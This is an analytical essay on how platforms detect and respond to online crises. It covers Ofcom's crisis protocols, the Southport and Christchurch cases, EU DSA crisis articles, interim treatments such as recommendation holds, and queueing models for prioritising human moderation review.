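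Relevant content means illegal content connected with terrorism, hate, harassment, stalking, threats and abuse, or foreign interference. For services that children are likely to use, it also includes abusive, hateful and violent content that is harmful to them.

The definition gives no number for a "significant increase", so each platform has to find its own equivalent of 130 reports. It also needs information from outside the platform, because a count of reports can't show whether there is a serious threat to public safety on the streets.

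The written protocol has to name the indicators the platform will consider and explain how it will monitor them and keep them up to date. Ofcom gives examples, none of them compulsory. The internal ones are information from complaints, such as a rise in their volume, and from content moderation, such as an increase in material that breaks the rules. The external ones are news reports and information from police and intelligence agencies, specialist organisations, civil contingency bodies, other online services and trusted flaggers (expert organisations with their own reporting channel).

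The protocol must also describe a crisis response team with members senior enough to make quick decisions. Once the platform decides that a crisis is happening or likely, it should deploy the team and its other measures "as soon as reasonably practicable". It might move moderators from other work or add more, and give them new guidance where the existing policy doesn't fit the material. It might also search for keywords or have human reviewers proactively look through trending or viral material connected with the crisis.

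Sweeps are especially useful because they don't depend on a user report or a high classifier score, so they can find the coded posts that the label loop leaves out of review. Reviewers' decisions on those posts can then go into the classifier's training data.

The measures also call for large services to open a dedicated channel for the police, but only after the platform has determined that a crisis is happening or likely. The police may know of a trend before it is visible on the platform, so their first warning would have to arrive by an ordinary route.

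Ofcom considers the 90-day limit a reasonable time to set up something more stable. Once the arrangement ends, the platform must analyse how the protocol worked and record its key decisions. Ofcom suggests checking whether the indicators were good enough, including whether relying on news reports alone led to timely activation. The platform doesn't have to publish the analysis or submit it unless Ofcom asks, so outsiders may never learn how long the decision took.

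Ofcom estimates that a large service would spend only £4,600–£10,900 on writing the protocol and £2,600–£10,100 on training its team. None of the main cost headings is specifically for monitoring the indicators day and night. Ofcom expects platforms to redeploy their existing moderators, and acknowledges that this takes them away from other work.

Several organisations wanted a broader definition that included pandemics and environmental disasters. Ofcom replied that its codes exist to help platforms meet their legal duties on illegal content and content harmful to children, so the codes can't cover disasters with no direct link to either. For the same reason, the measures exclude misinformation unless it is illegal or meets the Online Safety Act's definition of content harmful to children. Ofcom also left out search engines because it had little evidence that they spread such material quickly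 in a crisis.

Child sexual abuse, fraud, drugs, and suicide and self-harm content are out of scope for another reason. Ofcom argues that these harms are always present online and need routine, long-term action. For incident detection, they are part of the baseline. That is reasonable, but a persistent harm can still surge. If criminals flood a platform with fake refund offers on the day a large airline collapses, fraud could exceed what routine moderation can handle, and the platform would need its own incident plan.

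Ofcom recognises that a platform might put speed before accuracy during a crisis and remove more lawful posts, possibly including journalism and political speech. It doesn't recommend this, but considers a higher risk of false positives likely to be proportionate, partly because crises are rare. This reasoning depends on platforms rarely activating their crisis response. A platform with a low alarm threshold and no second check could activate it many times a year when there is no crisis, and remove more lawful posts each time.

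Antoniou (2026) points out in *Ofcom introduces crisis response measures under the Online Safety Act codes* that platforms themselves decide when to activate their crisis protocols and that Ofcom cannot formally declare a crisis. Some respondents to the consultation had feared that the government was acquiring emergency powers. Ministers do have some influence, because section 175 of the Act lets the Secretary of State direct Ofcom to issue a notice requiring a platform to state publicly what it is doing about a threat. The platform should then take the notice into account when deciding whether there is a crisis, but the notice doesn't settle the question.

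The measures are now in force. The government laid the amendments before Parliament on 18 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology laid before Parliament* (2026). Reed Smith says Ofcom issued them on 12 October, which fits the start date of 2 November and the 21-day interval in Ofcom's *Draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal content Codes of Practice* (2026). Ofcom's *Online safety regulatory documents* lists the earlier codes for user-to-user services as superseded on 2 November. On 16 November, Murray (2026) announced in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that he was laying a separate measure on children's recommender feeds before Parliament.

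### Meta's protocol and the Southport riots

Meta had a crisis protocol well before Ofcom asked for one. *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2022) describes Meta's internal framework for assessing the risk of imminent harm, on and off its platforms, and choosing policy and product measures in response. Meta created the framework after a recommendation from the Oversight Board, the body that reviews the company's content decisions, and consulted more than 50 outside experts. The public description is only a few paragraphs long. It says Meta wants to act quickly and consistently and to learn from past crises, but it doesn't name the indicators, the alarm levels or the people who decide.

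The riots of summer 2024 tested this protocol. On 29 July, a teenager killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online within hours, and the next evening a crowd attacked the town's mosque. Riots followed in other towns and cities over the next week.

In April 2025, the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should remove three Facebook posts from that period that it had left up. One called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The other two used images that appeared to be AI-generated. One image showed a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, above details of where to gather for a protest. The other showed Muslim men chasing a crying toddler outside Parliament.

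Meta designated the UK a high-risk location on 6 August, eight days after the murders and a week after the attack on the mosque. By then all three posts were on Facebook. The Board concluded that Meta had been too slow to use its crisis measures.

This delay was more likely due to Meta taking several days to decide that the disorder justified a national designation than to a lack of signals, although the published account isn't detailed enough to be sure. The riots were the main story on the national news from 30 July, and news reporting is one of the less noisy signals, so Meta would have known about them without statistics on user reports.

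In Meta's defence, nobody could know on the evening of 30 July that a riot in one town would spread across the country, and a protocol that started a national response to every local riot would produce many false alarms. But Meta could have begun with a smaller step than a national designation, such as having reviewers who knew the context check viral posts about Southport, and expanded it as the riots spread. A false alarm does less harm when the first step is small, so a platform can take that step on weaker evidence.

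An earlier designation wouldn't necessarily have dealt with every post either. The call to burn buildings broke Meta's ordinary rules on incitement, so a competent reviewer could have made the right decision without a designation. Meta accepted that it should have removed the post after the Board took up the case. The two images were harder to judge because their meaning depended on what was happening in the streets, and Meta continued to defend leaving them up.

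Ofcom's measures wouldn't have guaranteed a faster response. They would help by requiring a platform to monitor its indicators regularly and allowing it to act when a crisis is only likely. But the duty to act "as soon as reasonably practicable" starts only when the platform itself determines that there is a crisis or is likely to be one. A company that took a week to decide could still meet that part of the measures if it then deployed its team within an hour, though its post-crisis analysis ought to record the delay.

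Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a table of the company's responses, records that the Board later asked the company to stop relying on signals from external partners to enforce its rule on misinformation that risks imminent violence or physical harm. The Board wanted the Crisis Policy Protocol to include a "lever", a measure that Meta can switch on during a crisis, to provide staff and other resources for finding such material proactively. On 8 May 2026, Meta classified this as "Work Meta Already Does" and promised no further updates.

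That may be true, but outsiders can't check it because Meta hasn't published the protocol in detail. It is also hard to reconcile with Southport, unless Meta added the lever afterwards or used it too late.

Two other recommendations in the table would make triggers easier to judge. In one, about access to information during armed conflicts, the Board asked Meta to relax certain restrictions through the crisis protocol and announce publicly when it does. In the other, it asked for a system to detect spikes in removals that suggest Meta is deleting large amounts of acceptable content because of banned symbols. Such a system would flag wrongful enforcement without waiting for appeals to build up. Meta listed both as "Assessing Feasibility".

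Some surges are predictable because they coincide with scheduled events. The Board also recommended that Meta actively watch for emojis used to incite hatred before, during and immediately after major sporting events such as the World Cup, and in April 2026 Meta agreed to do so in full. A platform can bring in extra reviewers and lower its alarm thresholds before a tournament, then restore the usual thresholds when it ends.

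### Who decides under EU law

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act allows the European Commission to decide for itself that a crisis has begun. Article 48 provides for crisis protocols that platforms and public authorities agree in advance.

Under Article 36, the Commission can act when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must first recommend action. The Commission can then require very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess whether their services contribute significantly to the threat, take measures against it and report back. The platforms choose the measures, which must be proportionate.

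Under Article 48, the Board can recommend that the Commission start work on voluntary crisis protocols. Each protocol must define the circumstances it covers, the activation procedure, each participant's role and the safeguards for fundamental rights. It must also provide for a public report on the measures once they end.

| | Ofcom's measures | Article 36 | Article 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides there is a crisis | Each platform | The Commission, after the Board's recommendation | Whoever the agreed procedure names |
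| Public health emergencies | Only if they threaten public safety and are linked to relevant content | Yes | Yes |
| Binding | No, platforms may meet their duties another way | Yes, though platforms choose the measures | No |
| Time limit | 90 days | Three months, with an extension of up to three more | Set in the protocol |

An advantage of Article 36 is that a company can't avoid a response by failing to notice the crisis. But one public body has to recommend action and another has to decide on it before the platforms start their assessment. That could work for a war or an epidemic, which lasts for months. It is probably far too slow for a video that spreads within hours, so the platform will have to recognise that kind of incident itself.

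Article 48 could save time because the participants agree on the trigger before an incident happens. Having an agreed trigger would also make a late activation easier to spot. In November 2025, as part of its European Democracy Shield plan, the Commission announced that it would prepare an incident and crisis protocol under the Digital Services Act to help authorities coordinate their response to large cross-border information operations.

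## What happens to content while it waits

Even after a platform recognises an incident and calls in reviewers, each flagged item has to wait for someone to look at it. The platform must choose how to treat the item in the meantime, even if it chooses to leave it in place. The third premise of the argument for the fallback is that some interim treatment has drawbacks the platform and its users can accept.

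### How many views come before the verdict

A post's half-life is the time it takes to collect half of the engagement it will ever get. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, use half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. If engagement falls off exponentially and views follow the same pattern, the share of views that a post with half-life h has already had after a delay d is

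1 − 2^(−d/h)

| Delay before the verdict | Twitter | Facebook | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 47% | 14% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 hours | 99.9% | 79% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 24 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 56% | 8% |

The slower turnaround in the Facebook simulation by Makhijani and colleagues was 22 minutes. Platforms that signed the EU's 2016 code of conduct on hate speech promised to review most reports within 24 hours.

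A review decision that comes after four hours has almost no effect on how many people see a typical tweet. Its reach depends mostly on how the platform treated it while it waited. YouTube's much longer half-life in the table is an average that includes music and tutorials people watch for years. Footage of an attack probably gets its views much sooner, so the average likely overstates how much time there is to review it.

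The table also leaves out sharing. Schneider and Rizoiu model it with a self-exciting point process, in which every post makes further posts more likely for a while. Let n be the average number of further posts that each one directly sets off. If n is below 1, a single post leads to 1/(1 − n) posts in total, counting itself. If the response to each post decays exponentially with half-life h, and the platform removes the original and every copy after a delay d, the share of the further posts it prevents is

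2^(−(1 − n)d/h)

With Twitter's half-life of 24 minutes, this simple version gives:

| Further posts set off by each post (n) | Posts in total | Prevented by removal after 1 hour | Prevented by removal after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 42% | Almost none |
| 0.9 | 10 | 84% | 1.6% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 97% | 44% |

The most contagious posts keep spreading for longest, so late removal still helps. Schneider and Rizoiu similarly conclude that removal within 24 hours can reduce the harm from the most harmful content, even on a platform as fast as Twitter. But the difference between removal at one hour and at 24 is still more than half of the spread in the bottom row, and it is generous to assume that every copy is removed. An interim measure that starts within minutes can prevent most of that extra spread without requiring an equally fast review.

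### The options

In the earlier example, the video of the stabbing fills a quarter of the places in local feeds after round 6. Suppose the platform flags it then, and a reviewer reaches a verdict after round 12.

| Interim treatment | Recommended views in rounds 7–12 | Who is harmed if the flag was right | Who is harmed if the flag was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 20,800 | Viewers, the victim's family, anyone the video leads others to attack | Nobody |
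| Demote it (halve its odds once) | 12,700 | The same people, with fewer viewers | The uploader, who may never find out |
| Cap its reach at 1,000 more views | 1,000 | The victim's family and up to 1,000 more viewers | The uploader and the people who would have seen it after that |
| Recommendation hold | 0 | Followers, and people who find it by search or link | The uploader, especially one with few followers, and strangers who needed the warning |
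| Remove it and review on appeal | 0 | Few people on the platform, though investigators may lose evidence | The uploader, who also has to appeal, and everyone who wanted to see it |
| Switch off a feature, such as livestreaming | Depends on the feature | People who come across the video some other way | Everyone who uses the feature, most of whom did nothing wrong |

The effect of a demotion is hard to predict because "50% demotion" could describe two different policies. The estimate of 12,700 views is for a single halving of the video's odds of appearing, after which the loop continues and the video starts growing again from a lower level. If the platform halves the odds in every round, they shrink by 40% each time (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6), and the video gets only 3,600 views.

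A simple calculation shows when a hold is worth its cost. Let q be the probability that the flag is right, H the harm from one view of a violating video and B the benefit from one view of an acceptable one. Keeping the video out of feeds does more good than harm if

qH > (1 − q)B, which means q > B / (B + H)

If a view of violating content does nine times as much harm as a view of acceptable content does good, the platform should hold anything with more than a 10% chance of violating the rules. The right cut-off for a hold can therefore be far below the one for permanent removal.

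The calculation assumes that a wrongly held video loses its views for good, but a cooking video may get them the next day. If four-fifths of the views come later, the loss from the hold falls by four-fifths and the cut-off drops to about 2%. A warning to stay away from the station, however, is useless a day late. Holds therefore do the most harm to news and eyewitness reports, which people also upload in large numbers during an incident.

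If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to views, capping a video's views is never better than both holding it back entirely and showing it without a limit. If 1,000 views do more good than harm, 20,000 views do even more net good. A cap may still be useful because the platform can learn from whether the first few hundred viewers report the video or ignore it. A cap also limits the damage when the platform's estimate of q is badly wrong, as it may well be during an incident.

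### Circuit breakers

A virality circuit breaker slows or pauses the spread of a fast-growing item before anyone has decided whether it breaks a rule. The name comes from stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices fall too fast.

In *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) tested ways to limit misinformation using a model inspired by research on infectious disease and fitted to 10.5 million tweets about misinformation events during the 2020 US election. They simulated the same events with various measures in place, including circuit breakers, removal, bans on repeat offenders and prompts that make users think before sharing. Combining several measures at moderate strength reduced the spread substantially, although none of the commonly proposed measures was likely to do much by itself.

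A circuit breaker can prevent only a small share of engagement with harmful events. Suppose, hypothetically, that it applies to 20% of these events, starts after half of the engagement has happened, and halves the rest. It then prevents 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of all engagement with harmful events. Stopping the remaining engagement completely would raise that to 10%, and also starting before any engagement would raise it to 20%. Preventing more would require a more sensitive trigger to catch more events, which would bring more false positives.

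Election misinformation is also harder to contain than a single violent video, because the same false claim can appear in thousands of separately written tweets, and a circuit breaker that works on individual posts has to trip for each one. The simulation can't show how users would respond either. Some might take a pause as proof that the platform was hiding something and post screenshots.

### Christchurch, when YouTube took people out

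On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook's Chris Sonderby wrote in *Update on New Zealand* (2019) that fewer than 200 people watched the broadcast live and that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. The first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, so up to 300,000 got onto the service at least briefly.

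Dwoskin and Timberg (2019) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Inside YouTube's struggles to shut down video of the New Zealand shooting* that new copies reached YouTube as fast as one a second. Uploaders altered the footage so that software wouldn't recognise it. YouTube's managers eventually let the software remove the videos it flagged immediately, without human review. They also switched off some search functions, including the option to find the newest uploads.

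During the incident, YouTube did the opposite of falling back on human review. It relied more on its software and temporarily did without human reviewers.

The obstacle was probably delay rather than the number of reviewers. If checking a copy takes a minute, 60 people working without a break can keep up with one upload a second, and YouTube had access to thousands of reviewers. But even a short queue leaves each copy online for several minutes, during which other people can download it and upload it again.

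Taking reviewers out was reasonable here because YouTube had already made most of the judgement. It had decided that it didn't want footage of the killings on the service, so the remaining question about each upload was whether it contained that footage. Software can answer this tolerably well, and people add little by repeating the check a million times. They add more when a news report includes three seconds of the video, but the uploaders of such reports had to appeal after removal. YouTube accepted these false positives so that it could remove the footage faster.

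### Meta's thresholds after 7 October 2023

Meta also relied more heavily on software after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, temporarily lowering the thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The material was much more varied, with no single forbidden video for the software to match. Users were posting footage from both Israel and Gaza, often to document what had happened.

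The Oversight Board examined two of the resulting removals in expedited decisions that December. One involved an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City, which showed injured and dead people, including children. Meta's software removed the video and then rejected the user's appeal. The other involved a Facebook video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they took her hostage. Meta removed it under a rule against showing identifiable victims of such attacks, and later relaxed the rule for posts that raised awareness or condemned the attack.

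Meta restored both videos behind warning screens after the Board took up the cases. The Board agreed with restoring them and found that Meta should have had more human review, because lower thresholds had raised the risk of removing valuable posts by mistake.

In the hospital case, "remove first and review on appeal" had become removal followed by a second automated decision. Removal is an interim measure only if a person eventually reviews the item. Without that review, the item waits indefinitely and the first score becomes the final decision.

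After the two videos were restored, Meta still kept them out of recommendations, as it does with other posts behind such warning screens, although it now accepted that they raised awareness. The Board considered this disproportionate. The videos had the same reach as a post on a recommendation hold, even though their review was over.

The thresholds were also slow to return to normal, and were still at their lower level on 11 December, more than two months after the attack. Ofcom's 90-day limit would have allowed that, but a review every week or two might have shown that the classifiers were removing a lot of documentary footage.

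The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2023 that Meta had also changed the threshold for hiding comments on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment if its classifier scored it as 80% likely to be hostile, but lowered this to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the scores were accurate probabilities, one in five comments at the old threshold was acceptable, compared with three in four at the new one. The scores may have been less accurate in Arabic. A lower threshold is easier to defend for hiding comments than for deleting videos, because hiding a comment does less harm, but this change affected people who were living through the war.

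### Break-glass measures and the 2020 election

Facebook prepared emergency changes, which staff called "break glass" measures, for the November 2020 US election. Most changed how posts were ranked without removing them.

On 5 November, two days after polling day, Facebook announced that it was temporarily demoting posts that its systems predicted might be misinformation. Because the demotion relied on predictions, it didn't have to wait for a fact-checker. Facebook was also limiting the distribution of live videos that might relate to the election. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) of the *New York Times* reported that Mark Zuckerberg had agreed to give more weight to the company's internal quality scores for news publishers. This change made large news organisations more prominent and highly partisan pages less so, and it could take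 effect without a decision about any particular article.

Some evidence suggests that the measures worked. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi and colleagues estimated that views of untrustworthy news on Facebook fell by about a quarter while the measures were in place. They compared Facebook before and after the changes, so part of the fall may have had other causes, such as publishers posting different content around the election. They also pointed out that the measures overlapped with the experiment in which Guess and colleagues moved some users to a chronological feed. That experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an emergency version of the algorithm, which is another reason to be careful with its results.

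Three weeks before the election, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Facebook reduced the story's distribution while it waited for its fact-checking partners to review it. Zuckerberg later recalled that the reduction lasted about a week. In an August 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee, he wrote that the reporting turned out not to be Russian disinformation and that Facebook shouldn't have demoted it. He added that the company no longer demotes posts in the United States while it waits for fact-checkers.

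Facebook's treatment was fairly mild, since anyone could still open and share the story. It turned out badly because the story was political news that would soon be out of date, and the review had no deadline. A week is a long time so close to an election. If Facebook had promised to lift the demotion after, say, 24 hours unless a fact-checker had found a problem, the mistake would have been much smaller. But false stories would also have regained their reach whenever fact-checkers were too busy to review them in time.

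Uploaders also can't easily tell demotion from a lack of interest. Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they restrict a post's visibility, including by demotion, because they consider the post illegal or against their terms. It is less clear how this applies when a platform demotes a post on suspicion, before reaching a view.

### Review before wide distribution

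Some platforms cap reach as part of their ordinary design. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, describes a two-step process for Spotlight, its feed of public short videos. Software checks every submission before it gets any distribution. If a video then attracts more viewers, human moderators review it before it can reach a large audience. Snap's Jennifer Stout told a US Senate committee in 2021 that people reviewed Spotlight videos before more than 25 users could see them.

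The low cap makes human review practical because reviewers see only the videos that are about to reach a large audience, and many uploads never do. If a harmful video gets past the software, it reaches a few dozen people instead of a few million. Creators face a delay just as a video starts to become popular, which probably matters little for a dance and more for footage of a fire.

TikTok also checks uploads with software and may send a video for further review as it gains popularity or is reported. Under its 2023 Community Guidelines, two types of post are held back as ineligible for the For You feed, the main recommended feed: unverified information about an emergency whose details are still emerging, and potentially very harmful misinformation while fact-checkers review it.

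TikTok can apply its rule on emergencies quickly because the rule covers a whole category of posts, so TikTok doesn't have to suspect that a particular video is false. But nearly everything people post in the first hour of an emergency is unverified, including accurate eyewitness accounts. A platform that applied the rule strictly would have little to recommend about the event except posts from established news outlets.

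Both descriptions come from the companies themselves, and neither gives data on how often a video gets past the cap or how long a reviewer takes. But they do show that limiting an item's reach until someone has checked it is commercially possible. Snap can run the system every day partly because Spotlight is an entertainment feed whose users won't notice if a video arrives an hour late.

### Ofcom's measure on recommender systems

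In June 2025, Ofcom proposed something close to a general recommendation hold for the UK. It said platforms should not recommend material to users if there were signs it might be illegal, "unless and until it has been reviewed". The proposal didn't distinguish between adults and children. It came in the same package as the crisis protocols, which Ofcom then accelerated and published first.

The measure that emerged on 16 November 2026 is narrower. Murray, the minister for online safety, told Parliament that it would protect "child users from suspected illegal content in recommender feeds while it is assessed". His separate list of measures that strengthen protection for all users includes matching uploads against known terrorist material and having proper policies for sanctioning people who share illegal content, but not the hold on recommendations. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers,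 likewise describes the change as a requirement to take more precautions before recommending content to children.

The focus on children has a basis in Ofcom's other work, which in May had called content feeds children's "primary pathway to harm" (Ofcom, 2026). But it leaves a large gap for the kind of incident the original announcement mentioned. If illegal posts call for attacks on a mosque, the feeds of adults who might turn up matter most. For those adults, a platform would have to rely on its crisis protocol, which may or may not include a hold.

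The government's planned ban on under-16s using certain social media platforms, which LBC reports is due next spring, will further narrow the measure's effect. On those platforms, the children still lawfully using a recommended feed will then mainly be 16 or 17. Younger children will benefit from the measure on services outside the ban, or if they get past the age checks and the platform still treats them as children.

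Content can probably count as "reviewed" without a person reviewing it. In the 2025 announcement, Ofcom asked for "human moderators" to watch livestreams but didn't say that humans must do the review before recommendation, presumably on purpose. Murray spoke of content being "assessed" without saying by whom or what. Even if the final text did require a human reviewer, that measure would be optional, like the others in the codes, although Ofcom says that platforms which follow them count as complying with the related legal duties.

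An automated review could still be useful. A fast classifier might flag the video of the stabbing within seconds, and a slower model could then spend a minute analyzing the sound, the caption and the uploader's history. The second check helps more when the two models make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same reviewers' decisions, and neither model's training data included the coded phrase in the manifesto example, the second will repeat the first one's error and the hold will only add a short delay.

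The obvious objection to any such measure is that platforms will hold back lawful posts. Ofcom defended its crisis measures partly on the grounds that crises are rare. That defence doesn't apply to this hold, which operates every day and is therefore routine moderation, not a fallback, under the definitions used so far. A better defence is that a hold is a milder penalty than removal and that children lose little if a suspicious video reaches them late, though this is less convincing for a 17-year-old following a riot in their own town.

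Much also depends on what counts as an indicator. If a handful of user reports were enough, a coordinated group could remove a journalist's video from every child's feed. A platform could limit the damage by automatically releasing the video if no one has reviewed it within a few hours. But violating videos would then return to feeds whenever reviewers fell behind, which is the reverse of the problem in the laptop case.

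Campaigners criticised the November package for asking too little. Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after a 14-year-old who had viewed harmful content online died by suicide, told LBC that dropping the livestreaming safeguards would leave 16- and 17-year-olds with weaker protection. Ofcom replied that the government was going to restrict livestreaming for under-18s anyway. Ofcom kept a requirement for platforms to let users report imminent physical harm on a livestream, which it called "a step in the right direction" while accepting that more was needed. A report about a livestream has to reach someone quickly to be useful, because holding the content may come too late to protect any viewers.

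None of this is in force yet. The recommender measure is part of a package that amends four codes and creates a fifth, according to DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). Either House of Parliament can object during a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither does, Ofcom can issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects this in early 2027.

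## Which cases go to human reviewers, and in what order

The harm a recommendation hold does depends on how soon someone reviews the item. During an incident, reviewers can't get through every flagged case in time, so the platform has to choose which cases to give them and in what order. The fourth premise of the argument for the fallback is that enough of the right cases reach reviewers soon enough for their decisions to matter.

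### The trouble with sending uncertain cases

The simplest rule is to send reviewers the cases the classifier is unsure about. In the first example of the stabbing video, the platform removed anything that scored above 0.95, left up anything below 0.60 and referred the rest. Lykouris and Weng trace the idea to work by C. K. Chow on character recognition in 1957. If every mistake costs 1 and every review costs a fixed fee c, the best policy is to ask a person whenever

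min(q, 1 − q) > c

where q is the probability that the item breaks a rule. With a fee of 0.2, people get everything between 0.2 and 0.8.

Mistakes in moderation don't all cost the same, however. Let V be the number of views an item would still get if it stayed up, and let H and B be the harm and benefit per view from the calculation for holds. Leaving the item up costs qHV on average, and removing it costs (1 − q)BV. If the software picks the cheaper option, the expected loss without review is

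V × min(qH, (1 − q)B)

Take H = 9 and B = 1 again, and suppose that the scores are accurate probabilities.

| Case | Score | Views to come | What the thresholds do | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crude joke among friends | 0.80 | 40 | Send it to a reviewer | 8 |
| A news report on the stabbing | 0.97 | 40,000 | Remove it | 1,200 |
| A fast-spreading post that may be a call to violence | 0.05 | 40,000 | Leave it up | 18,000 |

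The thresholds send the reviewer the one case that hardly matters, partly because they ignore views and partly because they select scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. A review is worth most per view at a score of B/(B + H), which is 0.1 here, because holding the item and showing it are equally good at that point. For more severe violations, H is higher, so the most useful cases to review have even lower scores.

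Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. If the number of cases between 0.60 and 0.95 doubles, the platform sends reviewers twice as many, whether or not anyone is free to look at them.

### A surge, hour by hour

Suppose reviewers can decide 10,000 cases an hour and 9,000 normally arrive. An incident raises arrivals to 15,000 an hour for eight hours, so the backlog grows by 5,000 an hour and reaches 40,000. Arrivals then return to normal, but reviewers have only 1,000 decisions an hour to spare, so the backlog takes another 40 hours to clear and ends two days after the incident began.

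| Capacity per hour | Backlog after 8 hours | Wait for a case arriving then | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 hours | 40 hours |
| 11,000 | 32,000 | 2.9 hours | 16 hours |
| 12,000 | 24,000 | 2 hours | 8 hours |

Adding 10% to capacity reduces the peak backlog by only 20%, but it reduces recovery time by 60% because it doubles the spare capacity.

Reducing arrivals has a similar effect. If the platform could merge 3,000 duplicate reports an hour during the surge, the backlog would peak at 16,000 and clear in 16 hours without extra reviewers.

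In the example, each decision takes 1/10,000 of an hour of the team's time, or 0.36 seconds. If reviewers work in order of arrival, an extra case at the start of the surge adds 0.36 seconds to the wait for each of the 480,000 cases that arrive before the queue clears, or 48 hours in total. In general, the total wait that an extra case causes, including its own, equals the time until the queue next clears, which is close to zero on a quiet day.

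A better rule therefore sends a case to a reviewer when

V × min(qH, (1 − q)B) > w + dT

Here w is the cost of the reviewer's time, d is the average loss when a case waits an hour, and T is the number of hours until the queue clears. V should count only views that would come after the verdict.

Suppose w is 2 and d is 5, in the same units as the losses in the first table. On a quiet day the right-hand side is about 2, so even the crude joke is worth reviewing. At the start of the surge the right-hand side is 2 + 5 × 48 = 242, so the joke is no longer worth reviewing, but the news report and the possible call to violence still are, by a wide margin.

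A platform couldn't apply this rule exactly, because T depends on when the incident will end. The loss from waiting also depends on the interim treatment.

### Learning to defer

The rule so far takes the classifier as given and assumes that the reviewer is always right. Research on learning to defer drops both assumptions. Lykouris and Weng place papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) in this line of work, which trains two models on past cases with known answers and experts' decisions. One is a classifier, and the other, the rejector, predicts when to pass a case to the expert. Training tries to minimise

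the classifier's losses on the cases it keeps + the expert's losses on the cases passed on + a fee for each case passed on

The rejector therefore has to compare the classifier and reviewers on the same kind of case. Suppose the classifier gets satire wrong 30% of the time and reviewers get it wrong 10% of the time. For posts in a local slang that few reviewers know, the figures are 35% and 33%. If a review is worthwhile only when it lowers the error rate by more than five percentage points, satire should go to reviewers and slang shouldn't, even though the classifier does worse on slang. Once satire goes to reviewers, the classifier's mistakes on it no longer count, so the classifier can specialise in the posts it still handles.

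A trained rejector improves on a fixed band of scores, but it still uses a fixed penalty for sending a case to a reviewer and assumes that no case has to wait. A rejector trained on ordinary weeks might send reviewers 9,000 cases an hour in normal conditions, and it would send them 15,000 an hour during the surge.

### Adding a queue

Lykouris and Weng replace the fixed fee with a queue. In their model, at most one post arrives in each period. The software can identify the post's type, which represents everything a model can extract from it, but only a reviewer can tell which posts of a given type are harmful. A post does harm or good at a constant rate until its lifetime ends or the platform removes it.

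When a post arrives, the software keeps or removes it for the time being and decides whether to add it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the software chooses which waiting post to assign to them.

These decisions can lead to three kinds of loss. Classification loss occurs when the software has the wrong default for a whole type of post, perhaps because no reviewer has labelled an example. Idiosyncrasy loss occurs when the default suits the type but is wrong for a particular post that nobody reviews. Delay loss builds up while a post waits under a default that a reviewer will reverse.

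The basic algorithm, BACID, assumes that the software already knows how harmful each type tends to be. It admits a post to the queue if

βrℓ ≥ Q

In this formula, r is the expected loss per period under the better default, and ℓ is the post's lifetime, so rℓ is the expected loss if nobody reviews the post. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The scaling factor β is 1/√(Kℓₘₐₓ), where K is the number of types and ℓₘₐₓ is the longest lifetime.

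The settings of one of their simulations show how the rule works. There are two types of post, and the longest lifetime is 10,000 periods, so β is about 0.007. Half of the posts of the first type are harmful and they last 10,000 periods, so βrℓ is about 35. The algorithm admits such a post as long as no more than 35 others are waiting. Of the second type, 95% are harmful, so removing them all by default is nearly always right. They also last just 1,000 periods, which brings βrℓ down to 0.35, and the algorithm admits one only when no other post of that type is waiting.

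The queue length replaces T in the earlier rule, and the platform can count it directly. As the queue grows, a post needs a larger expected loss to enter it. When a reviewer becomes free, they get the oldest post from the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

Lykouris and Weng measure performance by regret, the average loss per period above that of an idealised benchmark with the same number of reviewers but no waiting. Up to constant factors, BACID's regret is at most

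w√(Kℓₘₐₓ) + K

where w (unrelated to the cost of time above) is the number of periods over which the benchmark may shift work to reviewers who come on duty later. If posts last 100 times as long, the main term grows tenfold. The worst-case regret of leaving everything to software, or sending everything to people, grows a hundredfold. No deterministic policy whose rules stay the same over time can improve on the square root in every setting.

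A fallback that sends every post to human reviewers can fail if posts arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose one post arrives every period and the only reviewer needs two periods for each. The queue grows until every post reaches the end of its lifetime before its turn comes, and from then on every verdict is too late. It would be better to review about half of the posts promptly and leave the rest to the software.

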